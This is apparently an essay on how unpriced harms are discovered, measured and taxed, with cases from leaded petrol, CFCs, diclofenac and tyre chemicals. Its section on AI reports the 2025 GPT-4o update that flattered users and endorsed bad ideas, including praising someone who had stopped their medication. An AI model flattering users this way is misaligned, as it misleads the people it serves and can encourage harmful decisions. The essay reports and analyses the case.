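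People are still finding out how far the harm extends. Young coho are small and well camouflaged, and nobody had systematically recorded deaths among them. Brown, Ivy and colleagues (2026), in *Roadway Runoff Induced Acute Mortality in Juvenile Coho Salmon*, kept 720 young coho in tanks beside a creek near Seattle during three spring storms in 2024. About 80% of the fish in creek water died, while all the fish in clean groundwater survived.

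### Where the time went

| | First wide use | First warning | Cause established | First rule | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1920s | 1925 | 1979 | 1974 | Sick workers, then better instruments |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1988 | 1976–78 | Chemists working out where the gas would go |
| Diclofenac in cattle | 1994 | 1996 | 2004 | 2006 | Missing birds |
| 6PPD in tyres | 1960s | 1980s | 2020 | 2023 | Dead fish after rain |

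Some of these dates are matters of judgement, especially the one for lead, where evidence accumulated over decades. But the delays clearly had different causes. The warning about lead came almost at once, but half a century of weak measurement and commercial resistance followed. People saw salmon dying and spent more than 30 years looking for the cause. India's regulators took only two years to act once they knew about diclofenac, but by then nearly all the vultures were dead. For CFCs, most of the delay came before anyone asked whether they were harmful.

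The table also leaves out every harm that nobody has found. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, note that people usually detect chemical damage only when it is severe and affects a species they care about: "dead vultures or dead salmon do not go unnoticed". An obscure snail species could disappear without anyone knowing. They therefore argue that most of the world's 350,000 or so registered chemicals can't be presumed harmless just because so few have a proven victim.

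### Ways of searching and what each one misses

Rowland and Molina followed a substance outwards, tracing how much people make, where it goes and what it turns into. The great advantage of this method is that it can work before any damage appears. A rough calculation could have raised concern about tyres too. A car tyre contains 40 to 100 grams of 6PPD. If about 1% turns into 6PPD-quinone, a single tyre produces enough to bring 4 to 10 million litres of water to 95 nanograms per litre. But to see why that matters, someone has to know that the reaction product exists and that a fish is sensitive to it. Someone tracing diclofenac would also have had to think of carcasses as a route to birds.

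Another approach is to look for anything strange in the outcomes themselves. This requires a long record from before the trouble started. British scientists could tell that the low ozone readings over Antarctica were new because their record went back to 1957. NASA had seen values near 200 units there as early as 1970, so a single low reading proved little. India had no comparable record for vultures. Even with good records, somebody has to decide which odd readings are errors and find out what caused the rest.

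Standard tests before release would probably have missed at least two of the four harms. Diclofenac is safe for people and cattle, and New World vultures tolerate it. Zebrafish and fathead minnows, two of the usual laboratory fish, are at least 100 times less sensitive to 6PPD-quinone than coho. A typical assessment covers one species of fish, one invertebrate and one plant, out of at least 5 million species on Earth. Only 11% of the chemicals registered in the European Union have any data on toxicity to aquatic life. Wider testing would help, as would releasing a product to a limited group first, but no test can include every species or every route of exposure.

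Frank and Sudarshan used a natural experiment, in which events outside the researcher's control expose some people and spare others. Cheap diclofenac arrived because a patent expired, so its timing had nothing to do with health in any particular district. Natural experiments are the most convincing way to measure a harm in the real world, but they can measure it only after the exposure has happened, and a small effect can easily be missed because places differ in so many other ways.

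Complaints and incident reports from refinery workers, birdwatchers and people who live near creeks can also reveal harms, including ones nobody thought to test for. They are cheap, and they work best when the harm is sudden and visible. Henderson's 999 doctors would have had nothing to report, since a patient with mild lead poisoning just seems tired or unwell. Someone also has to be paid to put the reports together, a step the Indian ornithologists found was needed when they compared notes.

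### Harms that reach everyone

Most of these methods depend on comparing exposed people with unexposed ones. Suppose every child in the world carries between 9 and 11 units of some pollutant, and each unit lowers a child's test score by half a point. The average child loses 5 points, but the most exposed children score only 1 point below the least exposed, so a study that compares these two groups will miss four-fifths of the harm. If every child carried exactly 10 units, the study would find no harm, even though each child would still lose 5 points.

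Lead came close to this. Exhaust carried it everywhere on Earth, and *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* puts the peak concentration in airborne particles at 100 to 2,600 times the natural level. Researchers had no unexposed population to study, so they had to compare the present with the past, using Arctic ice and hair that people had kept for generations. Frank and Sudarshan's study has a milder version of the problem, because their comparison districts also lost some vultures, which probably makes their estimate too low.

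Slow harms are hard to trace for a similar reason. If a disease becomes 1% more common each year, dozens of other things are increasing too, and any of them could be the cause. The predicted worldwide fall in ozone was this gradual, and scientists using satellites might not have been able to distinguish it from natural variation for a decade or more. They saw the damage early because it happened to be concentrated over one continent in one season. When an effect is spread evenly, the best hope is to work out the mechanism in advance, as Rowland and Molina did, or to introduce the product in some places before others so that there is a comparison group for a while.

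### False alarms and when to act

Searching harder for harms also produces more false alarms. Suppose researchers screen 1,000 suspected harms, of which 10 are real. Their test detects 80% of the real ones and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It therefore finds 8 real harms and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990 effects, so only about 14% of the flagged effects are real harms.

Suppose also that restricting a product costs the same whether or not it is actually harmful. Restricting everything on the list takes 57.5 restrictions to prevent 8 harms, so it is worthwhile only if each harm costs more than 7.2 times as much as a restriction. A second, independent test of the flagged effects, with the same error rates, greatly lowers this threshold.

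| | Effects flagged | Real | Share real | A harm must cost at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 57.5 | 8 | 14% | 7.2 times the restriction |
| After two tests | 8.9 | 6.4 | 72% | 1.4 times the restriction |

For most suspected harms, then, the sensible response to a first alarm is another test. But retesting takes time, and in this example it also misses 1.6 of the 8 real harms. Those drawbacks outweigh the benefit of retesting when the harm could be enormous or permanent and the restriction costs little. CFC sprays were such a case, since other propellants were available. The head of the US Food and Drug Administration described the case as "negligible benefit measured against possible catastrophic risk". Diclofenac would have been another if anyone had suspected it in 1996, because a similar painkiller, meloxicam, doesn't harm vultures.

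The second test also has to be independent. NASA's comparison with the South Pole station was a second test of this kind, and it gave the wrong result. Testing the same chemical on two species of hardy laboratory fish would add very little information.

Choosing better candidates helps as much as testing them better. If 100 of the 1,000 candidates were real harms, the same single test would yield 80 true findings and 45 false ones, so 64% of the findings would be true. A known mechanism, like the chemistry behind the CFC warning, is a good reason to test a candidate early.

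A tax is more useful here than a ban because it can start low and rise with the evidence. In the earlier example, a product does $30 of harm per unit, and leaving it untaxed loses society $450. If there is a 14% chance that the harm is real, the expected damage is about $4.20 per unit. A tax of that size recovers about $116 of that $450 if the harm is real and wastes about $9 if it is not. Across the list of 58, society gains about $930 from the 8 real cases and loses about $430 on the others. Collecting the taxes would use up the net gain if it cost more than about $9 each. In that case, a cheaper first step makes more sense, such as California's demand that tyre makers study alternatives.

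On balance, governments are likely to wait too long to act. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* observes that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of doing nothing are vaguer and arrive later. A company that has to reformulate its tyres knows what it will pay and can lobby about it, but the people who might benefit often don't know that they might.

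### Finding harms from AI systems

AI products reach far more people, far faster, than tyres or painkillers did, which leaves less time to notice a problem and fewer unexposed people to compare with. But the companies that run them have detailed records of use, which nobody had for leaded petrol.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse bad ideas. The company's tests had looked good, and a small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. Within days users were posting examples online, including praise for a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release. It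 later explained that it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

Within a weekend, complaints revealed a problem that testing had missed. User approval had not helped detect it, since people often enjoy being flattered. Much of the harm fell on users, so it is only partly an externality, but a user's family can also suffer when a chatbot encourages a delusion or a reckless decision.

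Detecting slower effects requires usage studies. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. False alarms are a severe problem at such low rates. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of the other users would produce about 8 million of them. The estimate also can't show whether ChatGPT harmed these people, helped them or had no effect, because it doesn't compare them with similar people who don't use it.

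Earlier that year, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had run a more controlled study, which followed nearly 1,000 people for four weeks and randomly assigned them to different types of chatbot and conversation. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

Public incident databases collect the more visible failures. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, and Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents in it for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The increase could reflect more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about it. Relying on news also creates the bias that Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci describe for wildlife, in which dramatic events with an identifiable victim are recorded and small losses spread over millions of people are missed.

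Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and disruption of critical infrastructure. A California law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition covers dangers that legislators had already imagined, such as injury caused by loss of control over a model. Under either law, a developer would probably not have to report an update that made hundreds of millions of conversations slightly worse. To find such harms, outside researchers would need access to usage records and, for comparison, a group of people who had not yet received the update.

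## Paying people to find and report unpriced harms

Somebody has to pay for the search for unpriced harms, even in a regime built on markets. The classic argument that markets are good at bringing out what people know also helps explain why they fail to do so for these harms.

### What prices can and cannot pick up

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, pointed out that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. One person knows of an idle machine, and another knows of a ship with room in its hold. No central board could collect all this knowledge, and Hayek argued that none has to, because people can coordinate by responding to prices. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise on it, although hardly any of them know what happened to the supply.

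Prices can lead people to respond correctly to a cause they have never heard of, which would help with undiscovered externalities, but only through trades. The price of tin rises because users who are short of it bid for what is left. India's vultures cleared away carcasses for free, so their services had no price that could rise when they died. A harm can affect the price of something else, as when houses on smoky streets sell for less, but only if buyers have noticed the smoke. A family that knew nothing about lead in soil would have paid full price for a house beside a busy road.

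Hayek accepted that prices have this limit. Benson (2024), in *Epistemic problems in Hayek's defence of free markets*, quotes a 1944 passage about deforestation and factory smoke where Hayek concludes that "we must find some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism". Benson adds that measuring such harms takes the same scattered knowledge that Hayek thought no government could collect, though nobody needs a detailed calculation to see that climate change could do more harm than litter.

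Finding a harm is a different task from measuring it, and it usually takes both local and scientific knowledge. Residents and local biologists knew which creeks had dead salmon after rain, but only chemists could work out what a tyre preservative turns into. Hayek conceded that experts may be best placed to hold such scientific knowledge. Neither the locals nor the chemists could have earned anything by trading on what they knew.

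The victims have a reason to investigate, but each has too little at stake. If a harm costs a million people $5 a year each, a $1 million investigation is well worth it for the group, yet no single victim would pay more than a few dollars towards it. Many don't know they are victims. That leaves the firm, which knows its product best but may prefer not to find out whether it does harm.

### Why a firm may choose not to test

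Suppose an activity earns a firm $100 but has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it does $2,000 of damage to strangers. A $20 test would show whether it is harmful. Without the test, society does best if the firm drops the activity and gains nothing, because the expected harm of $200 exceeds the $100 gain. With the test, the firm can go ahead only if the activity is harmless, so society's expected gain is 0.9 × $100 − $20 = $70.

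If the firm is instead liable only for harms it knew about, it also expects $70 from testing, since it has to stop when the result is bad. If it doesn't test, it keeps the full $100 and owes nothing. It therefore goes ahead without testing, and society loses $100 on average when it could have gained $70.

Strict liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. This removes this reward for ignorance if the firm has enough to lose. A bankrupt firm can't pay more than its assets, A, so going ahead untested is worth 100 − 0.1 × A dollars to the firm. That is less than $70 only if A is more than $300.

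| What the firm faces | Worth to the firm without a test | Worth with a test | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known harms | $100 | $70 | No |
| Strict liability, $200 in assets | $80 | $70 | No |
| Strict liability, $1,000 in assets | $0 | $70 | Yes |

The victims also have to win in court. If their chance of proving their case is q, the firm tests only if q × A is more than $300. Even a firm that could pay the whole $2,000 won't test if q is below 15%.

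For slow poisons the chance may well be that low. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, describes the usual case, in which a person falls ill decades after exposure with a disease that has many possible causes. To sue, the victim needs research linking the product to the illness, which the manufacturer is best able to do. Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for over 80% of the chemicals then in commerce, and blamed this partly on the liability rules. The problem is smaller for harms that appear immediately, or for a disease so rare that it points to one substance.

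Testing becomes even less attractive to a firm after its product has been on sale for a while. Suppose the product, if harmful, has already done $2,000 of damage and will do another $2,000 if sales continue. The victims have a 5% chance of proving the harm on their own, but would certainly win with the firm's test results. For a firm with ample assets, not testing is worth 100 − 0.1 × 0.05 × 4,000 = $80, while testing is worth 70 − 0.1 × 2,000 = −$130. Strict liability now gives the firm an incentive not to test, which is a strong reason to require tests before the first sale.

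Firms can also influence research done by others. Wagner (2004) argues that when the stakes are high, firms will pay to discredit public studies that suggest their activities are harmful. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2024) says that many corporations have postponed or reduced their liability by controlling the science on which lawsuits depend.

### Rewards for informants

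Employees sometimes know what their firm wants to keep quiet, and a reward can make it worth the risk of speaking up. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs the largest scheme for which recent figures are at hand, which covers securities fraud. Under the law described in the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), it pays people 10% to 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to successful enforcement with sanctions of more than $1 million.

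The scheme has clearly attracted whistleblowers. By late 2024 it had paid out more than $2.2 billion, including over $255 million to 47 people in fiscal 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Payments then fell to just over $60 million for 48 people in fiscal 2025, when the agency received about 27,000 tips, according to the law firm Outten & Golden. The agency rejected all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*, though payments recovered later in the year. An employee deciding whether to risk a career therefore has to guess whether the agency will pay, and how much, by the time the case ends.

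The bigger difficulty in copying this for externalities is that the reward is a share of a penalty, and only lawbreaking brings a penalty. Selling tyres that contained 6PPD was legal, so a chemist at a tyre company who had worked out in 1990 why the salmon were dying could not have claimed a reward.

A government could instead pay finders out of the revenue from the resulting tax. In the earlier example of a product that does $30 of harm per unit, the right tax raises $1,500 and makes society $450 better off each year. A finder's fee of 10% of the first year's revenue would be $150, well below the $450 gain. The fee could go to outside researchers as well as employees, which matters because often nobody inside the firm knows about the harm.

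People would game any such scheme. A fee that grows with the size of the harm gives an informant a reason to wait while the harm grows. The SEC's threshold has a similar effect, since a $900,000 fine earns the informant nothing and a $10 million fine earns at least $1 million. Fees would also attract many weak claims. The agency could withhold payment until an independent laboratory confirms the finding, but informants would then wait a long time for their money. A firm that expects its staff to report bad results also has another reason not to run tests, so rewards work best alongside a duty to test.

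### Duties to disclose and duties to test

Requiring firms to publish what they know about the harms they cause can lead them to learn less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are to customers.

In a simple example, a product costs nothing to make and has 1,000 potential buyers, whose values for it are spread evenly from $0 to $100. The product is equally likely to be harmless or to do $40 of harm to each user. At the most profitable price in each case, the firm earns $25,000 if buyers know the product is safe, $9,000 if they know it is harmful, and $16,000 if nobody knows which it is.

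If the firm must publish its results, testing gives it an even chance of $25,000 or $9,000, an average of $17,000. Without testing it would get $16,000, so the test is worth only $1,000. If the firm may hide a bad result and few firms test, buyers will assume that it hasn't tested, and it will still get $16,000. The average then rises to $20,500, and the test is worth $4,500. If the test costs $3,000, the firm will run it only when it is allowed to hide the result.

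Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, since firms that may keep results secret hide the bad ones but also report more good ones. Under strict liability the choice makes no difference, because customers know they will receive compensation and so don't care about the results, and the firm builds the risk into its price.

Their model is about harm to customers, and externalities are a harder case. If the $40 of harm falls on strangers instead, self-interested buyers pay the same whatever the test shows. Without liability, the firm earns $25,000 regardless, so the test is worth nothing to it under either rule. If a bad result would lead to a tax, the firm would expect to lose money by testing. The incident-reporting laws for AI developers have the same weakness, to the extent that they require a company to report what it finds but not to look for it.

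A duty to supply safety data before sale avoids the problem by requiring the firm to investigate. But someone has to specify the tests, and a firm can pass them all without learning about other risks. Polinsky and Shavell note that American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but need not test them with a heavier one or check how long the cables last. Mattress makers must test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

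Some harms are also too rare for any laboratory to detect. Wagner cites a calculation that showing a cancer rate below one in a million, with 95% confidence, would take three million exposed animals and three million unexposed ones. Wagner calls such gaps in knowledge "trans-scientific" and separates them from gaps that exist only because nobody bothered to test, which are the only kind a law can close.

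Regulators could also charge firms for failing to test. In the example of the $20 test, a charge of just over $30 on any untested activity would be enough to make testing worthwhile, because the firm would then keep less than $70 by skipping the test. Victims wouldn't have to prove anything, and the regulator wouldn't have to know which products are harmful. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes that courts encourage testing by treating a failure to test a chemical as a public nuisance in itself, even if nobody could show an injury. Both ideas depend on the test being a good one.

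### Audits, insurers and investors

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, hope that private scrutiny can do much of this work for AI. Insurers charge risky firms more, auditors check firms' claims, large buyers set conditions in their procurement standards, and investors examine companies before investing. All four need information, so they call for AI companies to make standard disclosures on matters such as computing power, incidents and error rates. Firms that reduce their risks would then find it easier to raise money and win contracts. The paper doesn't claim that market forces would be enough to protect society.

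Tomei and colleagues value an investment at E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected profit, σ(X) is the standard deviation of the profit and λ is how much the investor dislikes variation. An AI project with an expected profit of $10 million, a standard deviation of $4 million and a λ of 0.5 is worth $8 million to the investor. If the project also does $9 million of harm to strangers, it is still worth $8 million to the investor, because the harm isn't part of the profit. They acknowledge that the formula leaves out externalities unless someone adds them.

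Liability would make the investor account for some of the harm. If there is a 20% chance that a court makes the company pay the full $9 million, the expected profit falls to $8.2 million and the standard deviation rises to about $5.4 million. The project is then worth about $5.5 million to the investor, who still goes ahead even though it harms society overall.

The paper's case studies fit this pattern, since none shows private scrutiny uncovering a harm to strangers that nobody was going to have to pay for. Owners of commercial buildings put on new roofs when premiums rose, but the roofs protected their own property. Zoom hired outside security firms and improved its encryption after its users, who could have left, became worried. NASA held its Apollo suppliers to strict standards because it needed the rockets to work. Only the BP case involved large harm to outsiders, and the investor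 pressure that Tomei and colleagues praise came after the 2010 oil spill, when the company faced $65 billion in clean-up and legal costs.

Insurance may even discourage a firm from learning about its risks. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) shows that when insurance is available, this knowledge can have negative value to the firm. Suppose 10% of firms are dangerous, nobody knows which, and each pays a premium of $200. If a firm that can't easily change what it does tests itself and the insurer sees the result, its premium will become $2,000 if it is dangerous and nothing if it isn't. The average is still $200, so a cautious firm would rather not test.

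Audits look more useful, because an auditor can examine confidential records that a company would never publish. But a firm that chooses and pays its own auditor can switch to another if the findings would cost it money. A regulator could instead assign auditors, pay them from a levy on the industry, and ask them to look for effects on people who aren't customers. An auditor who only checks a company's own claims has no reason to look for those effects.

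Procurement has an advantage the other three lack, because a government is supposed to care about people other than itself and can demand evidence about harm to third parties when it buys AI. Tomei and colleagues suggest borrowing from an American procedure for medical devices, in which a maker gets quicker approval by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This would be a poor model for undiscovered harms, because showing that a new product is equivalent to an older one proves very little if the older one does harm nobody has noticed.

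### Betting on welfare

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a way of using markets that doesn't require anyone to list harms. Under futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and people bet on which policies will raise it. A proposal becomes law when the betting clearly shows that it would increase expected welfare.

It works roughly as follows:

1. The legislature defines a score, say from 0 to 100, that officials will calculate some years later. Hanson suggests starting with GDP and adding measures of things like health, leisure and the environment.
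2. For each proposal, traders buy and sell two claims, both of which pay $1 per point of the eventual score. One counts only if the proposal passes, and the other counts only if it fails.
3. If the first claim trades at $72 and the second at $70, the market expects the proposal to add two points, and it becomes law.
4. The exchange cancels all trades in the claim that doesn't count and returns the money.

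This would give people a way to profit from knowing about an unpriced harm. Suppose India had run such a system in the late 1990s and included death rates in its measure. A trader who noticed more deaths in districts that had lost their vultures could have bet on a lower score. The price would have reflected the harm before anyone knew that a painkiller was responsible.

Registering the harm is not enough to correct it, because traders can only judge proposals that somebody has made. Nobody in 1998 would have thought of banning a cattle drug to save human lives. A broader proposal, such as requiring new farm drugs to go on sale in half the districts first, might have had a chance. Traders could have backed that without knowing which drug was dangerous.

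The harm also has to show up in the measure. GDP would count the laundry bills of Pigou's smoky town as output, and a score with no entry for wildlife would have missed the harm to the salmon. The legislature therefore still has to decide whose losses count. It must also protect the figures from tampering, since people have a reason to falsify a score that decides laws. Slow harms are less profitable to trade on. A trader who spots a 10% mispricing earns 10% a year if the claim pays out in a year, but less than 0.5% a year if it pays out in twenty, unless other traders come to agree sooner.

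Hanson points to the good record of betting markets in general. They have predicted American elections better than opinion polls and Hewlett-Packard's printer sales better than the company's official forecasts, and orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts. But these questions are all answered fairly soon, and the price does not determine the outcome in any of them.

That second difference is the basis of the most serious objection to futarchy. The prices compare how well the country does if a proposal passes with how well it does if the proposal fails. This differs from the proposal's effect, because its passing may itself be a sign of how the country is doing.

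Consider a proposal to investigate some unexplained deaths. Suppose there is an even chance that a hidden harm exists. The score will be 60 if it does and 80 if it doesn't. An investigation would add 5 points if there is a harm to find and waste 1 point if there isn't, so on average it adds 2 points and should go ahead. But suppose such proposals pass 80% of the time when there really is a hidden harm, and 20% of the time when there isn't, because people who suspect something push for them. Then:

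- If the proposal passes, the expected score is 0.8 × 65 + 0.2 × 79 = 67.8.
- If it fails, the expected score is 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 80 = 76.

The betting makes a useful investigation appear to cause an 8.2-point loss. The traders are acting sensibly, since anyone who priced the claims by the true effect would lose money. Even a weak link between there being a harm and the proposal passing can produce an apparent loss. With these numbers, it is enough to hide the 2-point gain if the proposal passes 56% of the time when there is a harm and 44% of the time when there isn't.

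Defenders of futarchy reply that the problem mostly goes away if the market makes the decision. Officials with private suspicions can then act on them only by trading, so the price already includes what they know. Critics answer that traders have private information too. If traders who expect bad times tend to raise the chance that an investigation is approved, approval is still a sign of bad times, and everyone has to price it that way.

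Another reply is to decide some proposals by coin toss and count bets only in those cases, so that whether a proposal passes doesn't depend on the state of the country. But this also makes manipulation cheap. Suppose 1% of proposals go to a coin toss and officials follow the prices in the rest. A bet that a proposal will do well then counts only one time in 200, when the proposal goes to a coin toss and passes. A company that gains $1 million if a harmful proposal passes could afford to risk up to $198 million on misleading bets, because it would nearly always get the money back. Honest traders would have to tie up similar sums to oppose it.

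The objection seems right, and it matters more for unpriced harms than for most uses of futarchy. A typical externality changes national welfare little compared with ordinary economic swings, so even a weak correlation between a policy's adoption and economic conditions could swamp the policy's effect. Futarchy looks more promising for large, sudden changes. In his more recent essay *Futarchy Futurism*, Hanson reports that the idea is now getting its first substantial trials and says that it is better at stopping "a few big bad lumpy changes" than a slow decline caused by many small decisions. The harm from leaded petrol built up slowly, so futarchy looks less suited to preventing harms like it.

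Betting could still help on a smaller scale. If a regulator introduces a product in randomly chosen districts first, people can bet on the difference in death rates or school results between those districts and the rest. Random selection makes it possible to attribute that difference to the product, and the regulator could use the betting prices as an early warning of which products to examine.

### Paying firms to use what they know

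In *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, Andrei and Garlappi (2025) propose that each firm receive (a − A) × p, where a is the firm's level of some useful activity, A is the average across all firms and p is a price. The regulator announces a schedule in advance, then uses it to set p once an outcome has been observed.

Suppose the activity is spending on cybersecurity and the average firm buys 10 units. The schedule sets the price p at $5 per unit if the year turns out badly for network security and $1 if it turns out well. A firm that bought 14 units receives $20 in a bad year and $4 in a good one, while a firm that bought 6 pays the same amounts. The payments add up to zero across all firms, so the scheme costs the treasury nothing. A firm with reason to expect a bad year will buy more protection, and it does not have to tell the regulator why. For a harmful activity the price is negative, so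 firms that do more than average pay.

In the model, this does better than any tax based only on public information, and it rewards firms for learning more. It uses the scattered knowledge Hayek described, even though the externality has no market. But the regulator must already know which activity affects which outcome. Before 1974, nobody would have thought of tying a payment on spray cans to the state of the ozone layer. The regulator also has to decide how much a better or worse outcome is worth to society, because that value sets p.

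## Turning a known harm into a price

Once someone has found a harm and decided that it counts, a regulator who wants to tax it needs a dollar figure per tonne, mile or other unit of whatever causes it. Nobody can observe this figure directly, so regulators estimate it in steps.

Suppose some factories emit 50,000 tonnes of a pollutant a year.

1. The pollutant reaches a million people.
2. Breathing it raises each person's chance of dying that year by 1 in 100,000, which means about 10 extra deaths.
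3. The regulator values preventing a death at $10 million, so the harm comes to $100 million a year.
4. Dividing by 50,000 tonnes gives a price of $2,000 a tonne.

Because the steps are multiplied together, an error in any one of them changes the price by the same proportion. Suppose the tonnage is accurate to within 5% and the exposure to within 20%, but the true risk of death could be three times higher or lower, and the right value for a death could be double or half. If these errors are independent, the price could plausibly lie anywhere between about $540 and $7,400. Agreeing on the value of a death would narrow the range only to about $660 to $6,100. Knowing the risk exactly would narrow it to about $980 to $4,100, so the physical effect is the largest source of uncertainty in this example.

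That is often true of slow poisons. In a population of a million, about 9,000 people die in an ordinary year, and 10 extra deaths are very hard to detect. In the vulture study, allowing each state to have its own trend cut the estimated effect on deaths by more than half.

The $2,000 is also an average, while a Pigouvian tax should equal the damage from one more tonne. The two are the same if deaths rise in proportion to emissions. If doubling emissions would quadruple deaths, one more tonne does twice the average damage and the tax should be $4,000.

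*Losing the Endangerment Finding*, a 2026 series from the American research institute Resources for the Future, applied the same steps to real rules. It estimated how much more vehicles and power plants would emit after recent and proposed US rollbacks, then how wind and chemical reactions would spread the pollution, sometimes over hundreds of miles. It estimated that the added pollution would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, mostly in the Midwest and East.

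### Where the money values come from

The $10 million comes from the small risks that people accept for money, and does not measure what any particular person's life is worth. Suppose workers in one job have a 1 in 10,000 higher chance of dying each year than workers in a similar job, and earn $1,000 more a year. For every 10,000 such workers, employers pay an extra $10 million in wages each year and, on average, one more worker dies.

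Economists estimate this trade-off by comparing wages across many jobs, but dangerous jobs also tend to be dirty or exhausting, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra pay is for the danger. People with few alternatives accept danger for less, so the method puts a lower value on the lives of the poor. Frank and Sudarshan used $665,000 per life in India. With that value, the factories' pollution would still kill ten people but would cost $133 a tonne instead of $2,000.

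House prices can reveal the cost of a local nuisance. If a house beside a busy road sells for $20,000 less than a similar one two streets away, at 5% interest the buyer is accepting the traffic in return for $1,000 a year. But the two houses may differ in other ways that affect their prices. And people who don't mind noise tend to buy the noisy houses, so the discount probably understates what the noise would cost an average family.

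Nobody buys or sells the survival of salmon in a creek, so economists use surveys to ask what people would pay for it. Surveys are the only one of these methods that can measure the value people place on something they never use. However, respondents are not spending real money, so they may name a sum that expresses general support. If a household offers $20 to save 1,000 fish and $22 to save 100,000, the value per fish is about 90 times higher when the researcher asks about the smaller number. The answers also depend on whether the survey asks what people would pay or what they would accept, as with the pensioner and the café.

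The cost of repair is easier to find, since a contractor can quote for cleaning a river or filtering a town's water. But it may be far higher or lower than the cost of the damage itself. A $300 filter won't cure a family that is already ill, and no contractor can bring back an extinct species.

More basically, wages and house prices can't be used to value a harm that people don't know about. When buyers didn't know about the lead in the soil beside busy roads, an economist relying on house prices there would have concluded that it did no harm. Surveys fail in the same way unless they first describe the harm, and then the answers depend on the description.

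When people don't understand a risk of death, a regulator can take the physical effect from medical research and the value from people's choices about risks they do understand. This is much harder when a harm has no familiar equivalent. The GPT-4o update that flattered users made many conversations slightly worse, and no wage or house price reflects what people would pay to avoid that. A permit price wouldn't help either, because it measures what it costs firms to cut emissions, not the effects of those emissions.

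### The social cost of carbon

One of the most ambitious attempts to price a harm is the social cost of carbon, the value today of all future damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) put it at $190 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

EPA used four linked models. The first projects population, income and emissions to the year 2300. The second calculates how much an extra tonne of emissions warms the world. The third converts the warming into deaths, lost crops and other damage, and puts a money value on them. The fourth discounts future damage, converting it into a smaller sum today. EPA ran the models 10,000 times with different assumptions drawn from the plausible range, then averaged the results.

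The discount rate matters a great deal because most of the damage is decades away. At a constant 1.5% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $226 today. At 2.5% it counts as $85. At 7%, one of the two rates EPA used during the first Trump administration, it counts as $1.15. EPA's 2023 estimate of the damage from a metric ton of carbon dioxide is $120 if the discount rate starts at 2.5%, $190 at 2% and $340 at 1.5%.

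The discount rate comes from the formula r = ρ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person, η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and ρ is how much less a person's welfare counts only because it comes later. With ρ at 0.5%, η at 1.2 and growth of 1.25%, for example, the rate is 2%. In a model run where the economy grows slowly, the rate is lower, so damage to a poorer future counts for more.

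Economists cannot settle ρ by measurement alone. Some argue that any value above zero discriminates against people for being born later. Others reply that a value near zero implies people today should save an unreasonably large share of their income. In a survey of economists that EPA cites, the most common answer was zero and the average was 1.1%. EPA chose its rates to match market interest rates, but acknowledged that the choice is partly ethical.

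The damage estimates are less secure than they look. EPA used three damage models, which gave totals of $233, $219 and $238 for a tonne emitted in 2030. Two of them, DSCIM from the Climate Impact Lab and GIVE from Resources for the Future, also break down their totals.

| Damage per tonne emitted in 2030 | DSCIM | GIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Health | $179 | $104 |
| Agriculture | $4 | $103 |
| Labour productivity | $47 | Left out |
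| Energy | −$4 | $10 |
| Coasts | $3 | $2 |
| Total, as EPA gives it | $233 | $219 |

The two totals are close, but the models' estimates for farming differ by a factor of about 25. Taking the higher figure in every row gives a total of $342, and taking the lower one, with labour at zero, gives $106. The match between the totals is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

EPA says both models also leave out a lot, including most changes in rainfall, damage from extreme weather and ocean acidification. It notes that leaving out a type of damage implicitly values it at zero, and concludes that $190 is probably too low.

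Newer research has mostly raised the figure. *Heat stress adds $41 per ton to the estimated cost of carbon* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports a study of how much less people produce in the heat. The $41 is close to the labour figure in DSCIM, while GIVE has no labour figure. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) found that allowing for differences in warming between seasons adds about 16% to the estimated loss of economic growth by mid-century.

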